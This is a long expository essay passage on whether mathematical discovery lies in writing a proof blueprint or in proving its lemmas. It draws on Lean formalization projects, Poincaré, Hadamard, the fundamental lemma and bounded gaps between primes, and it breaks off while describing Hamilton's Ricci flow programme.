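# Does mathematical discovery lie in the proof outline or in its lemmas?

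## What a proof blueprint is and what the question asks

A proof blueprint is a plan for a long mathematical proof that people intend to check by computer. It lists the definitions and lemmas (intermediate results) that lead to a main theorem and records which depend on which. Blueprints are common in large projects that use Lean, a programming language and proof assistant that checks every step of a proof. Writing a definition, statement or proof in such a language is called formalization. A proof written in ordinary mathematical prose is called an informal proof.

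In a blueprint, someone writes an outline of which lemmas to prove and how they combine, and other people or AI systems then prove the lemmas one at a time. This division of labour leads to the general claim that mathematical discovery happens in writing the outline, and that proving the lemmas is routine work for less skilled people or for AI. That wording is a reconstruction, and the remarks mathematicians have made are narrower and concern particular projects. Whether those remarks support the general claim depends on what kind of work proving a lemma involves.

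### Lean, its kernel and the sorry placeholder

Leonardo de Moura launched Lean at Microsoft Research in 2013, and the first official release followed in June 2014, according to the Lean Language Reference's *Introduction*. Lean's kernel is a deliberately small program that only checks whether proofs are valid. People rarely write the fully detailed proofs that the kernel checks. They write tactics, commands such as "argue by induction" or "simplify", and each tactic produces a piece of detailed proof for the kernel to check. A bug in a tactic therefore does not threaten the soundness of the whole system, according to the Lean Language Reference. Background mathematics comes from Mathlib, the shared Lean library of definitions and proved theorems. *Formalising the h-principle and sphere eversion* (Massot, van Doorn and Nash, 2022) put its size in September 2022 at almost one million lines,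 from more than 250 contributors.

Lean also has a placeholder for a missing proof, `sorry`. Lean accepts a file that contains it, with a warning, and later proofs may cite the unproved lemma as if it were established. A user can therefore prove a main theorem from lemmas that nobody has proved yet. The Lean Language Reference's chapter *Validating a Lean Proof* explains that the editor shows its blue double check mark beside a theorem even when something the theorem depends on contains `sorry`. To find the gap, the user has to ask for a list of the axioms behind the theorem. The same chapter separates two easily confused questions, whether a theorem has a valid proof and what its statement means, and the kernel checks only the proof.

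### Nodes, edges and colours

Each definition, lemma or theorem in a blueprint is a node, and an edge between two nodes means that one relies on the other. In leanblueprint, the tool that most of the projects below used, the author writes ordinary mathematical text in LaTeX and adds a few commands. The documentation, PyPI's *Lean blueprints*, lists the main ones: `\lean` gives the name of the matching Lean declaration, `\uses` lists the nodes that a statement or proof relies on, and `\leanok` records the author's claim that the Lean version is complete. A statement and its proof can have separate `\uses` lists, because stating a lemma may require one definition and proving it may require several other lemmas.

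People deliberately declare these edges by hand. When Han, Commelin and Massot (2023) discussed generating them automatically on Zulip, the Lean community's chat forum, Johan Commelin wanted an explicit source of truth for the dependency tree, and Patrick Massot, who wrote the tool, called the lack of automation an important feature. The graph in such a blueprint therefore records how its writers think the parts of the proof depend on each other. Newer tools, such as the one in *LeanArchitect* (Zhu, Monticone and colleagues, 2026), instead extract the dependencies from the Lean code.

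The tool draws the graph as a web page and colours it by progress. The default colours have these meanings:

| Colour | Status of the node |
|---|---|
| Orange | Not ready: the blueprint itself needs more work here |
| Blue | Someone can now write the statement in Lean |
| Green | Lean contains the statement |
| Light blue | Someone can now work on the proof |
| Light green | Lean contains the proof (or, for a definition, the definition) |
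| Dark green | The node and everything it rests on have proofs, or the node is already in Mathlib |

A newcomer who wants something to do looks for a leaf lemma, an unproved lemma whose declared dependencies all have proofs. The colours are accurate only if the markers behind them are. Asher, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Numina Fuse*, distinguish the recorded status of a node, which any person or AI agent can set, from its checked status, which Lean confirms. They also consider whether the Lean statement means what the source says, and in their system evidence of this comes only from human and AI reviewers.

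### From Flyspeck to leanblueprint

Software engineers were drawing up blueprints by the 1970s, and Lumsdaine, in *Blueprints for formalisation in Coq*, describes how the practice spread to large formalizations as proof assistants matured. Flyspeck, the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, did the most to shape the practice in mathematics. The conjecture states that no packing of equal balls is denser than the cannonball pyramid, which fills π/√18, or about 74 per cent, of space. Thomas Hales and Sam Ferguson announced a computer-assisted proof in 1998. Twelve referees worked on it for years and quit exhausted, and Hales, frustrated by the delay, set out to have proof assistants check all of it. The collaboration finished in 2014. Hales (2024), in *The Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture*, estimates that the project took roughly 20 work years and half a million lines of proof script.

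The team worked from a new text, Hales's book *Dense Sphere Packings: A Blueprint for Formal Proofs*. Hales, Adams and colleagues (2015), in *A formal proof of the Kepler conjecture*, call its proof "the blueprint proof" to distinguish it from the original. They made the book's chapters as independent of one another as they could and broke long proofs into series of short lemmas, so that groups in Pittsburgh, Munich and Hanoi could work at the same time. Seven-letter codes linked each lemma in the book to its formal counterpart while the numbering kept changing. Hales describes the definitions and lemma statements as the project's specification, and says that any formal proof of a lemma advances the project, "no matter where, how, or by whom it is produced". Massot (2025), in *Coordinating large formalization projects*, recalls that 700 of the lemmas carried cash bounties and that about ten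 people collected some. A bounty makes sense only if the sponsor expects that an outsider can prove the lemma from its statement and a little context.

Massot built leanblueprint in 2020 for a project on sphere eversion, the theorem that one can turn a sphere inside out smoothly, without creasing it, if the surface may pass through itself. He, Floris van Doorn and Oliver Nash completed the main theorem on 12 November 2022, according to Reservoir's *The sphere eversion project*. By September 2025 Massot had listed three dozen projects that used the tool, including Fermat's Last Theorem. He gives a blueprint three functions: preparing the mathematical content, distributing and tracking the work, and refining the content as the project goes along. The last function fits poorly with the idea that a blueprint is a finished plan that others merely execute.

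### The infinitude of primes as a small blueprint

Take the theorem that for every number N there is a prime larger than N. A blueprint for it needs two lemmas. The factor lemma is the statement that every integer above 1 has a prime factor. The factorial lemma is the statement that no prime up to N divides N! + 1, where N! is the product 1 × 2 × … × N. In Lean, with both lemmas still unproved, the outline looks like this:

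```lean
import Mathlib

theorem factor_lemma (n : ℕ) (h : 1 < n) :
    ∃ p : ℕ, p.Prime ∧ p ∣ n := by
  sorry

theorem factorial_lemma (N p : ℕ) (hp : p.Prime) (hle : p ≤ N) :
    ¬ p ∣ N.factorial + 1 := by
  sorry

theorem larger_prime (N : ℕ) : ∃ p : ℕ, p.Prime ∧ N < p := by
  have h : 1 < N.factorial + 1 := by
    have := Nat.factorial_pos N
    omega
  obtain ⟨p, hp, hd⟩ := factor_lemma _ h
  refine ⟨p, hp, ?_⟩
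  by_contra hle
  exact factorial_lemma N p hp (by omega) hd
```

The last block is the combining step. Since N! is at least 1, the number N! + 1 is greater than 1, so by the factor lemma some prime p divides it. The factorial lemma rules out any p up to N, so p is larger than N. The combining step thus derives the theorem from the two lemmas, neither of which alone establishes how many primes there are.

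Neither lemma depends on the other, so two people can prove them at the same time. For the factor lemma, the smallest divisor of n greater than 1 must be prime, because any smaller divisor of it above 1 would also divide n. For the factorial lemma, a prime p up to N is one of the numbers multiplied together in N!, so it divides N!. If p also divided N! + 1, it would divide the difference between the two, which is 1. A third person can meanwhile write the combining step, which uses the lemmas' statements but not their proofs.

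Large projects use the same independence. In November 2023 the mathematician Terence Tao and many volunteers began to formalize the polynomial Freiman–Ruzsa conjecture (PFR), a result about sets whose pairwise sums take few distinct values, which Tao and three co-authors had just proved. In an early message in the Zulip Chat Archive, a participant pointed to a covering lemma that could be done independently of everything else (it was already in Mathlib). Even where a central definition was missing, people could start by assuming a few placeholder lemmas about it. The paper also has an appendix that derives the conjecture in about a page from a reformulation in terms of entropy. This combining step looked easy to formalize early, long before the entropy result it rests on.

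The small example also shows that a lemma's statement belongs to the outline, and only its proof is left to fill in. The factorial lemma can be proved in two sentences, but stating it required deciding to look at N! + 1, and whoever wrote the outline had already made that decision.

### What filling a lemma can mean

"Filling a lemma" can mean finding a proof when nobody involved knows an argument, writing out in full a known proof that the published text abbreviates, or translating a complete informal proof into Lean. The claim that lemma work is routine is far more plausible for translating than for finding, and much loose talk about lemmas depends on confusing the two.

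When Tao (2023) formalized a theorem from one of his own papers, nothing remained to be found, yet a proof of less than a page took 200 lines of Lean. In the paper, he asserts without proof that log(eᵗ + a) is convex in t for every a > 0. This is a calculus exercise (the second derivative is aeᵗ/(eᵗ + a)², which is positive), but writing out all the details took about 50 lines. Massot and colleagues had a similar experience with barycentric coordinates, the weights that express a point as an average of the corners of a triangle or its higher-dimensional analogue. They needed the fact that these weights vary smoothly when the point and the corners move together. An informal proof would leave this unexplained, but they had to prove it using a change-of-basis formula and the smoothness of determinants.

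One person can also write the blueprint and another translate it into Lean. According to an appendix to *On a density conjecture about unit fractions* (2021), the paper's formalization ran from January to July 2022, and the first author began with no experience of Lean. The blueprint included many "obvious" steps that the paper had omitted, and it rearranged some proofs to make them easier to formalize. The translation depended on this blueprint, but writing it required no knowledge of Lean.

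These distinctions matter for the best-known remark in favour of dividing the work. Tao called it remarkable how much "decoupling" Lean and a blueprint achieve together. He noted that contributors can prove a lemma without fully understanding the global proof, mathematicians who do understand it can work on the blueprint without knowing the mechanics of Lean, and Lean experts can tune definitions without knowing the field. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation* (2026) likewise cites the PFR project as one where non-experts could take on local lemmas without holding the whole proof in mind. But the proof already existed. In another post Tao (2023) wrote that he had taken the blueprint largely from the paper, and that the mathematical side of the project was as important as the formalization side. The volunteers were writing out the existing proof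 and translating it into Lean. Their success is good evidence that those jobs divide well, but it doesn't show who could have found the proofs of the same lemmas a year earlier.

### Outlines of known and unknown proofs

The PFR blueprint is a known-proof outline, meaning that the theorem and its lemmas had informal proofs before anyone drew the graph. The blueprints for unit fractions and for sphere eversion, which follows work Mikhail Gromov published in 1973, are also known-proof outlines. Such an outline can still contain new parts. Hales divides formalizers into scribes, who reproduce the original faithfully, and revisionists, who overhaul it, and he counts himself among the revisionists. In 2007, while the Flyspeck text was still growing, Christian Marchal proposed a different way of cutting space into cells, and Hales rebuilt the proof around it.

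When an outline is written before a proof is known, its lemmas are conjectures. Some may be false, and a true one may be as hard to prove as the theorem. The Kepler conjecture is again an example. In 1953 László Fejes Tóth proposed the first detailed strategy for proving it, based on a conjectured density bound for a certain weighted average of cells. Hales remarks that a slightly modified form of that bound implies the Kepler conjecture by a short argument, so the step from lemma to theorem is easy. The bound is plausible but was still unproved when Hales wrote his retrospective, and the eventual proof of the Kepler conjecture took a different approach.

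Outlines for proofs that are not yet known have become more common now that projects attempt new mathematics directly in Lean. kirancodes.me's *How to (actually) prove it* contrasts most blueprints with that of the Equational Theories Project, in which Tao and collaborators set out to develop new results in Lean rather than formalize old ones. The project's graph has a core of finished nodes, with new experiments added at the edge. AI systems that write their own outlines face the same uncertainty about each node. In *Goedel-Architect* (2026), a lemma that the prover fails to prove is diagnosed as either false or too hard to prove.

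### Three tests for where discovery lies

"Discovery" is too vague a word for us to settle the question by inspection, so the claim needs tests it could fail. The test of first appearance is to find where the new idea first occurs, whether in the choice of lemmas, the wording of one statement, or a lemma's proof. We can often find this in dated drafts, chat logs and a blueprint's version history, though the idea may have been on a blackboard before anyone recorded it in a file.

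In the withholding test, we remove one part and see whether the problem stays unsolved. Fejes Tóth's strategy has been public since 1953, but nobody has completed a proof that way because its bound remains unproved, so here the test suggests that the discovery lies in the lemma. The result depends on who is trying to solve the problem, since a specialist or a current AI prover may be able to supply a missing proof that a student could not. Any verdict therefore has to include which solver is assumed.

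In the failure test, we suppose that a part of the proof is wrong and work out what happens to the result. Sometimes another lemma can replace it and the theorem still holds, but in other cases the theorem has to be weakened or the whole approach abandoned.

These tests disagree in the primes example. The new idea is the number N! + 1, which first appears in the outline. A student without that hint would be stuck, while a student without the two lemma proofs could restore them in minutes. The failure test instead points to the factor lemma, which contains nothing new but is the node on which the argument depends most heavily. If the factorial lemma were false, the product of all primes up to N, plus one, could replace N! + 1 with little change to the rest. But if the factor lemma were false, no choice of number would be safe, because the number chosen might have no prime factor.

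## The case that discovery lies in writing the outline

Many mathematicians have ranked planning a proof above carrying it out. Henri Poincaré asked in 1908 what good it does to admire the mason's work in a great building if we cannot understand the architect's general plan, a passage that Hamami and Morris (2019) quote in *Plans and Planning in Mathematical Proofs*. Neither Poincaré nor the other older writers cited below had proof assistants in mind, and none proposed handing the lemmas to someone else. The argument that follows is a reconstruction that combines their remarks with those of people who have run formalization projects.

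The case for the outline rests on three claims: whoever writes the outline decides which statements matter, a good planner chooses each statement so that known methods can prove it, and proving the statements then takes skill and patience but no new idea.

A classical theorem shows how the claims fit together. Every prime p that leaves remainder 1 on division by 4 is a sum of two squares, for example 13 = 9 + 4. One short proof uses the Gaussian integers, the numbers a + bi where a and b are whole numbers and i² = −1. Its outline has two lemmas:

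- The square-root lemma is the statement that p divides x² + 1 for some whole number x.
- The factorization lemma is the statement that Gaussian integers, like ordinary whole numbers, factor into primes in essentially one way.

To combine them, we factor x² + 1 as (x + i)(x − i). The prime p divides this product but neither factor, because (x ± i)/p is not a Gaussian integer. If p could not be factored further in the Gaussian integers, then by unique factorization it would have to divide one of the two. So p = (a + bi)(c + di), where neither factor is ±1 or ±i. Taking squared absolute values gives p² = (a² + b²)(c² + d²) with both factors greater than 1, so p = a² + b². For p = 13, we can take x = 5, since 13 divides 5² + 1 = 26 = (5 + i)(5 − i), and 13 = (3 + 2i)(3 − 2i) = 3² + 2².

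Standard methods prove both lemmas. The square-root lemma follows from Wilson's theorem, that p divides (p − 1)! + 1, and the factorization lemma follows from division with remainder, just as it does for whole numbers. The outline therefore leaves a student with two exercises, and without it the student would have no reason to think of using i to prove a statement about whole numbers.

### Choosing which statements matter

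Poincaré writes in *L'Invention Mathématique* that anyone can combine known mathematical objects in new ways, but the possible combinations are endless and most are useless. To create is to make the few useful ones: "Invention is discernment, choice." He also holds that a proof is a series of inferences in a certain order, and that the order is "much more important than the elements themselves". By his own account, he could not add without mistakes and played chess badly, yet he could follow long proofs because he saw the reasoning as a whole and where each piece belonged.

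Jacques Hadamard, whose book on mathematical invention builds on Poincaré's essay, described what he pictured while going through the proof that some prime is larger than 11. He saw the primes up to 11 as a confused mass, their product as a point some way off, and the product plus one as a second point just beyond the first. The prime he wanted was a place between the mass and the first point. Nothing in this picture concerns divisibility. Hadamard says he learns nothing about any single step of the argument from it, but uses it to remember how the steps fit together. He also says he does not feel he has understood an argument until he can grasp it as one idea. His picture resembles a blueprint's dependency graph with the text of the lemmas removed.

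Introspection by two eminent mathematicians is weak evidence about how discovery works in general. Hadamard's failure with the Dirichlet problem is better evidence. The problem is to find a function that satisfies Laplace's equation inside a region and takes given values on its boundary. Hadamard tried for years to reduce it to infinitely many linear equations in infinitely many unknowns, and Ivar Fredholm succeeded after starting in the same direction. Physical intuition led Hadamard to represent the function as the potential of a single layer of charge on the boundary, but the solution needed a double layer. Hadamard had the technique and the general approach, so the withholding test suggests that he lacked the right intermediate object. The case is not entirely clear-cut, since Fredholm also had to develop a theory of the equations that the double layer produces.

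Mathematicians often state such choices in their published papers. Hamami and Morris cite a paper by Carel Faber and Rahul Pandharipande on the λg conjecture, a statement in algebraic geometry. Faber and Pandharipande announce that they will first show that the conjecture is equivalent to a formula, then that the formula satisfies certain linear relations, and finally that those relations have at most a one-dimensional space of solutions. A reader can see why these steps would be enough to prove the conjecture without knowing how to carry out any of them.

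Hamami and Morris argue that a plan of this kind belongs to the mathematician and that the written proof only reports what the mathematician did. They imagine a computer that finds the same proof by random search. The two texts would be identical, but we would hesitate to say that the computer's proof had a plan behind it. If they are right, a blueprint's graph can list every lemma and dependency and still leave out the reasons for choosing them. In the later *Understanding in Mathematics* (2023), they propose that understanding a proof amounts to rationally reconstructing its plan. Their account covers finished proofs, and the earlier paper leaves planning during discovery for further work. The account therefore supports the importance of outlines more directly than it supports the claim that discovery happens in them.

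### Bringing each lemma within reach

A list of relevant statements is of little use if every one of them is as hard as the theorem. In the *Scientific American* interview *AI Will Become Mathematicians’ ‘Co-Pilot’*, Terence Tao says that people who attack an unsolved conjecture begin by breaking it into smaller pieces, but often end up with harder problems than the one they started with. He says it is easier to make a problem harder than to make it simpler. On the outline view, a good decomposition is a discovery because the planner has found some of the rare statements that are easier than the theorem and still strong enough to imply it.

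George Pólya made a similar point for students in *How to Solve It* (1945), which divides problem solving into understanding the problem, devising a plan, carrying it out and looking back. We have a plan, he writes, when we know at least in outline which calculations or constructions we have to perform, and the main achievement in solving a problem is "to conceive the idea of a plan". Carrying the plan out mainly takes patience. He also calls it an important operation of the mind to devise an auxiliary problem, which we consider only because it may help with the original one. Every lemma in a blueprint is an auxiliary problem that someone had to devise.

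Alexander Grothendieck, who rebuilt algebraic geometry in the 1950s and 1960s, went further and tried to remove the hard steps altogether. In a passage of his memoir *Récoltes et Semailles* reproduced on nLab, he pictures the unknown as a stretch of hard marl that is difficult to penetrate. The sea advances silently and nothing seems to happen, but the water eventually surrounds the marl. In a 1986 letter to him, Jean-Pierre Serre described the method as enveloping and dissolving a problem "in a rising tide of general theories" rather than attacking it head-on.

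In blueprint terms, the planner adds definitions and general lemmas until no single node is difficult. The Gaussian integers are a small example. A question about sums of squares is awkward in the whole numbers, but in this larger number system it becomes a question about factorization, which Euclid's method already handles. The rising sea is the best support for the claim that lemmas can be made easy enough to prove, because it suggests that a theorem's difficulty depends on the definitions around it and that a planner can change them.

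The method is also laborious. Serre's letter mentions the burden of "so many thousands of pages", and The Big Questions' *The Generalist* (2014) introduces the letter by remarking that Grothendieck's philosophy might have had its limits. The method counts in favour of the outline only if the outline includes the definitions, as blueprints do but a bare list of lemmas would not.

### What remains once the plan exists

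Poincaré's recollections partly support the claim that the work left after the outline needs no new idea. He had spent fifteen days trying to prove that the functions he later called Fuchsian could not exist. One night he drank black coffee, could not sleep, and by morning had established that one class of them did exist. Writing out the results took a few hours. He says sudden insight never provides the result of a long calculation, only a starting point for it. The calculation has strict and complicated rules and demands discipline, attention and will.

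Hadamard likewise describes the later stage of checking a result and stating it precisely as rather mechanical. But he adds that the precise form of an intermediate result sometimes has features nobody foresaw, which can redirect all the work that follows.

Poincaré's essay also contains a case that fits the outline view badly. After finding more Fuchsian functions, he set out to construct all of them and overcame every obstacle except one, which he had to solve to complete the work. Deliberate effort only showed him more clearly how hard it was. The solution came to him later, as he walked along a street during his military service. He already had the plan and most of the pieces, but one piece still required a new idea. A defender of the outline view can answer that the plan was incomplete until Poincaré knew how to deal with that piece. But if every hard step counts as an unfinished part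 of the outline, the claim that lemma work is routine becomes true by definition.

### Few planners and many provers

Another argument is that if few people can write a good outline but many can prove a stated lemma, progress depends on the supply of outlines. The people who write them should then get most of the credit for a new theorem.

Poincaré wrote, without offering data, that most people lack the intuition of mathematical order and cannot follow higher mathematics at all. Others have a little of it, along with a strong memory and great powers of attention, so they can learn the details one after another and sometimes apply them, but they cannot create. Only people with more of this intuition can hope to invent.

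Ian Stewart, in his foreword to Pólya's book, gives a more concrete reason why planning is hard to teach. Coaches for the International Mathematical Olympiads found that students learned to solve problems through talent and practice on many hard problems, rather than by following Pólya's strategies. Stewart thinks this is because the strategies work only for someone with a large store of knowledge to apply them to.

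Stewart's own example began when a colleague, Mark Roberts, showed him a diagram for a problem from astronomy, the Hénon–Heiles system, which has exactly eight periodic solutions, five stable and three unstable. Both men knew that the same pattern occurs in a different problem, Hopf bifurcation, when the system has the symmetry of an equilateral triangle. For technical reasons Hopf bifurcation could not be the explanation, but the coincidence led to a research programme that had run for three years when Stewart wrote. He concludes that nobody would have seen a possible connection without having both problems in mind at once. Once someone has pointed it out, many more people can work on the consequences.

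The scarcity argument is weakest in its claim that many people can prove the lemmas. That may be true of lemmas from a finished proof, but if the problem is still open, fewer people may be able to prove a particular hard lemma than were able to write the outline.

### How project leaders describe the division of labour

Tao's remark about decoupling describes much the same division of labour that the outline view needs. In the Scientific American interview he went further and foresaw "project manager mathematicians" who can break up a complicated project and delegate the parts. Slides from the Topos Institute (2022) make a similar point about the Liquid Tensor Experiment, in which about 15 contributors formalized a theorem of Dustin Clausen and Peter Scholze in Lean. Contributors could choose subprojects that suited them without needing to understand the big picture, because the proof checker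 ensured that the parts fitted together.

When the Polynomial Freiman–Ruzsa project ended, Tao (2023) wrote in *Project completed! Thoughts and reflections?* that he had spent most of his time organizing the blueprint and coordinating people, and had contributed only about 5 per cent of the code. He compared a blueprint to a programming language that humans compile. Floris van Doorn, one of the formalizers, replied that it is not easy to write a proof in enough detail for an outsider to formalize one lemma without knowing its context. Tao hoped that other mathematicians could lead projects in the same way, but Johan Commelin cautioned that Tao had received so much help partly because the project was high-profile.

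Like the decoupling remark, these are weak evidence about discovery, because the projects began from known proofs. Tao told *Scientific American* that the fastest way to formalize a result is to find the human proof first. One of his posts during the project even counts against the scarcity argument. He wrote that a larger project would need a significant group of people to develop its blueprint, and that one could recruit mathematicians familiar with the content for the job. The skill he describes is explaining a known proof in small steps, but the scarcity argument depends on the rarity of a different skill, finding the proof.

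The "project manager" remark is also a problem for this view. Tao says these managers would not understand all the mathematics in their projects. If so, some of the insight has to come from the specialists who receive the pieces.

### Whether an untested outline is only a guess

One objection is that anyone can list lemmas that would imply a famous conjecture, but the list is a guess until somebody proves them. Tao raised a version of this worry about AI in 2026, as reported in The Decoder's *Terence Tao argues AI could bring division of labor to math*. He said that if AI systems generate strategies and nobody verifies them, the result is a flood of untested ideas.

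Poincaré provides some of the best evidence for the objection. His insights came with a feeling of complete certainty, but he admits that this feeling often deceives us and that we find out only when we try to construct the proof. He adds that the false ideas would usually have been elegant if true, so the sense of beauty that he credits with selecting good combinations also lets some bad ones through. Poincaré (1907), *Intuition and Logic in Mathematics*, compares intuitive mathematicians to bold cavalrymen whose conquests are quick "but sometimes precarious".

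Defenders of the outline can reply that guesses vary greatly in quality and that judging them is the rare skill. In Poincaré's account, useless combinations never enter the inventor's mind, much as an examiner sees only the candidates who have passed an earlier examination. On this view, the discovery consists of picking a set of lemmas that are likely to hold, before any proof exists.

A moderate difference in this judgement about single lemmas can make an enormous difference to results over a long proof. Suppose that an outline has 20 lemmas, all of them necessary, and that each independently has a 95 per cent chance of being true and within reach. The outline then works about 36 per cent of the time, so a planner who writes three such outlines has a good chance that at least one will work. If the chance for each lemma falls to 70 per cent, only about one outline in 1,250 works. These figures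 exaggerate the contrast, because real lemmas are not independent and people can often repair a failed one.

The reply rebuts the charge that all untested outlines are equally worthless. It also makes an outline's value depend on a track record, since we can tell good judgement from luck only by seeing how a planner's lemmas turn out over many attempts. A defender who now says that Fejes Tóth's strategy for the Kepler conjecture was not a good outline, because its density bound is still unproved, is judging it with hindsight. The planner's judgement that a lemma is within reach is evidence about where discovery lies only if it comes before the attempt to prove the lemma.

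### What the view predicts

If the view is right, a person or an AI system that has failed on a problem should be able to solve it when given an outline. To test this, we would supply the outline without any proofs of its lemmas and allow the same amount of time again. Comparisons of AI provers with and without an outline roughly follow this design. But if the outline's writer already has a full proof, the lemma statements contain information that came from proving them, such as the exact hypotheses that make each one true. A fair test therefore needs outlines written before the proofs existed.

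If a good planner has already done the creative work in the outline, fixing a wrong lemma should usually require changing only a few declarations in the blueprint, for example to add a missing hypothesis or correct a constant. The faults that Tao reported in the Polynomial Freiman–Ruzsa blueprint, such as omitted measurability assumptions, were of this kind.

A variation on the theorem about sums of squares shows what the opposite result would look like. Suppose someone wants to prove that p has the form a² + 5b² whenever p divides x² + 5 for some whole number x. The natural outline is the old one with √−5 in place of i. It looks just as plausible, but its factorization lemma is false, because 6 equals both 2 × 3 and (1 + √−5)(1 − √−5), and none of these four factors splits further. The theorem is also false, since 3 divides 1² + 5 but does not have the form a² + 5b², so adding a hypothesis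 to the lemma would not save it. The planner would have to change the main statement and find a replacement for unique factorization. If good planners' outlines often failed this badly, it would be hard to maintain that the planning had left only routine work.

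## The case that discovery lies in proving the hard lemma

Some theorems remained unproved for years because a single lemma was missing, even though every specialist knew the outline. If the outline had contained the discovery, these specialists should have been able to finish the proof. They could not, so on this view the discovery lay in proving the lemma. Like the outline view, this general claim is a reconstruction, based here on four episodes in which we can date both the outline and the missing lemma.

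### The fundamental lemma

In 1967 Robert Langlands set out conjectures that connect number theory with automorphic forms, which are highly symmetric functions. In the 1970s he planned to attack some of these conjectures with the trace formula, an identity that links geometric information about a group of symmetries to information about its automorphic forms. His method compares a group G with a smaller group H and works only if certain finite sums for G equal matching sums for H. Arthur (2010), in *The Work of Ngô Bao Châu*, explains that Langlands called the claim that these sums are equal a lemma because it looked like a family of combinatorial identities that somebody would soon prove.

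According to the International Mathematical Union's *Ngô Bao Châu*, Langlands first gave the lemma to a graduate student, then to another, then tried it himself and consulted colleagues. After three decades mathematicians had proved only a few special cases. Many had begun to assume the lemma and build on it, so a large body of theory would have collapsed if it had turned out to be false.

Each sum is a weighted count of finitely many objects, which is why the problem looked combinatorial. Hales (2011) reports in *The fundamental lemma and the Hitchin fibration* that purely combinatorial attempts failed, and one of his early calculations suggests why. He worked out an identity of this kind for two small groups. The sum for the first group depended on the number of points on an elliptic curve (a curve given by a cubic equation in two variables) over a finite field. The sum for the second group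 had the same formula, but with a different elliptic curve. The sums agree because the curves are connected by a special kind of map, an isogeny, which guarantees that they have equally many points, and rearranging terms would not reveal this connection.

Mark Goresky, Robert Kottwitz and Robert MacPherson therefore tried a geometric plan, treating each sum as a count of points on a space called an affine Springer fibre and comparing the spaces for G and H. Ngô Bao Châu and Gérard Laumon used a version of this plan to prove the lemma for one family, the unitary groups. Ngô then faced two obstacles in the general case: the plan used a symmetry that the spaces usually lack, and it depended on a conjecture about their cohomology (an algebraic summary of their shape) that nobody could prove in general.

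Ngô avoided both obstacles by studying the spaces in a family instead of one at a time. Nigel Hitchin had introduced this family, the Hitchin fibration, in 1987 for a different purpose. *Le lemme fondamental pour les algèbres de Lie* (Ngô 2008) describes its fibres as global analogues of the affine Springer fibres. Within the family, a complicated identity is a limit of simple ones, so Ngô could check the simple identities by direct calculation and then prove that equality still holds in the limit.

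Langlands, who wrote the outline, says in *Review of Le lemme fondamental pour les algèbres de Lie* that the finished proof contains "a very great deal of which I have only an uncertain understanding". So he did not have the idea that completed his outline, and he found that idea hard to follow even in print. The withholding test gives a clear result here, because for about thirty years the specialists had everything except the lemma's proof and could not supply it.

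Some of the progress did come from changing the outline. Ngô's methods apply only to number systems of positive characteristic, in which adding 1 to itself enough times gives 0. Jean-Loup Waldspurger had already shown that this case implies the case Langlands needed, and that it was enough to work with the groups' Lie algebras, which are simpler. Ngô therefore proved a more convenient statement than the one the students had received.

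### Bounded gaps between primes

Langlands underestimated his lemma, but Daniel Goldston, János Pintz and Cem Yıldırım (GPY) identified theirs precisely in print. In 2005 they announced a proof that, for any given fraction of the average gap, some neighbouring primes are closer together than that. Their method also came close to proving that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by less than some fixed number. Green (2007) explains in *Three topics in additive prime number theory* that a single stronger estimate would be enough to prove this.

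The method fixes k shifts h₁, …, hₖ and gives each n a weight, which is large when the numbers n + h₁, …, n + hₖ have few prime factors. If the weighted average number of primes among these numbers is above 1, then some n must give at least two primes, and their difference is at most the largest difference between two shifts.

To compute this average for n of size about x, we need to know how evenly the primes are spread over arithmetic progressions such as 2, 5, 8, 11 and so on. Goldston, Pintz and Yildirim, in *The Path to Recent Progress on Small Gaps Between Primes*, measure this by the level of distribution. The primes have level θ if they are evenly spread, on average, over progressions whose common difference d goes up to about x to the power θ. The Bombieri–Vinogradov theorem of 1965 gives θ = 1/2. From formulas in Zhang (2014), in *Bounded gaps between primes*, the weighted average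 works out as

k/(k + 2l + 1) × (2l + 1)/(l + 1) × θ,

where l is a whole number that we choose when setting the weights. The first fraction is always below 1 and the second always below 2, so the average is always below 2θ, though it comes as close to 2θ as we like when l is large and k is much larger. At θ = 1/2 the average therefore stays just under 1, while any level above 1/2 would be enough. GPY described the remaining distance as "within a hair's breadth".

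They also asked in print whether methods from the 1980s could close it. Étienne Fouvry, Henryk Iwaniec, Enrico Bombieri and John Friedlander had gone beyond 1/2 in some settings, sometimes as far as 4/7. Friedlander explains in *Prime Numbers* that this did not immediately help because the earlier results dealt with a fixed remainder, for example the primes that leave remainder 2 on division by d. In GPY's method, the relevant remainders change with d. Goldston (2013) says in *Zhang's Theorem on Bounded Gaps Between Primes* that several mathematicians tried and failed to adapt the methods. Kannan Soundararajan had meanwhile shown that better weights of the same general type could not succeed, so attention shifted to the estimate.

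In April 2013, eight years after GPY's announcement, Yitang Zhang submitted a proof that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by less than 70 million. He made two new observations. The first was that the weights still work almost as well if they use only values of d without large prime factors. The second was that the error can be controlled for these values, because each one factors as r × q with r close to any size we want. To find r, we multiply the prime factors of d one at a time and stop just before the product reaches the target size. If every prime factor is below 100, for instance, r is within a factor of 100 of the target.

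This freedom let Zhang use the methods of the 1980s for d up to about x to the power 1/2 + 1/584. He took k = 3,500,000 and l = 180, for which the formula above gives about 1.0005, before a small loss from leaving out the other values of d.

Zhang proved a weaker estimate than the lemma in GPY's outline and changed the weights so that it was sufficient. Pintz (2013), in *Polignac Numbers, Conjectures of Erdős on Gaps between Primes*, and Goldston both point out that he did not establish the level of distribution above 1/2 that the lemma requires. The estimate serves as the lemma in Zhang's proof, while the change of weights belongs to the outline. Zhang himself calls the observation behind the estimate the most novel part of the proof, which favours the lemma.

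Later the same year, however, James Maynard found a way to do without the estimate, using weights that treat each number in the pattern separately. Terence Tao found essentially the same results at the same time. Friedlander says that the Bombieri–Vinogradov theorem is amply sufficient for Maynard's argument, and Kontorovich (2014), in *Levels of Distribution and the Affine Sieve*, notes that any level of distribution above zero would be enough. The theorem no longer depends on estimates like Zhang's, though they still help lower the numerical bound.

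The episode supports both sides. Specialists who had GPY's outline were stuck until Zhang proved a hard lemma, but within months a better outline made that lemma unnecessary. Soundararajan's result covered only weights of a certain type, so it did not establish that the difficulty lay in the estimate, as it had seemed to.

### Hamilton's programme and Perelman

The Poincaré conjecture states that a finite three-dimensional space without boundary, in which every loop can shrink to a point, is a three-dimensional sphere. Richard Hamilton introduced the Ricci flow in 1982 and developed a strategy for proving the conjecture with it. The flow changes the shape of a space over time according to its curvature and tends to even out that curvature. But parts of the space may pinch off before this process finishes. Hamilton planned to cut the space just before a pinch, cap the cut ends and let the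 flow continue.

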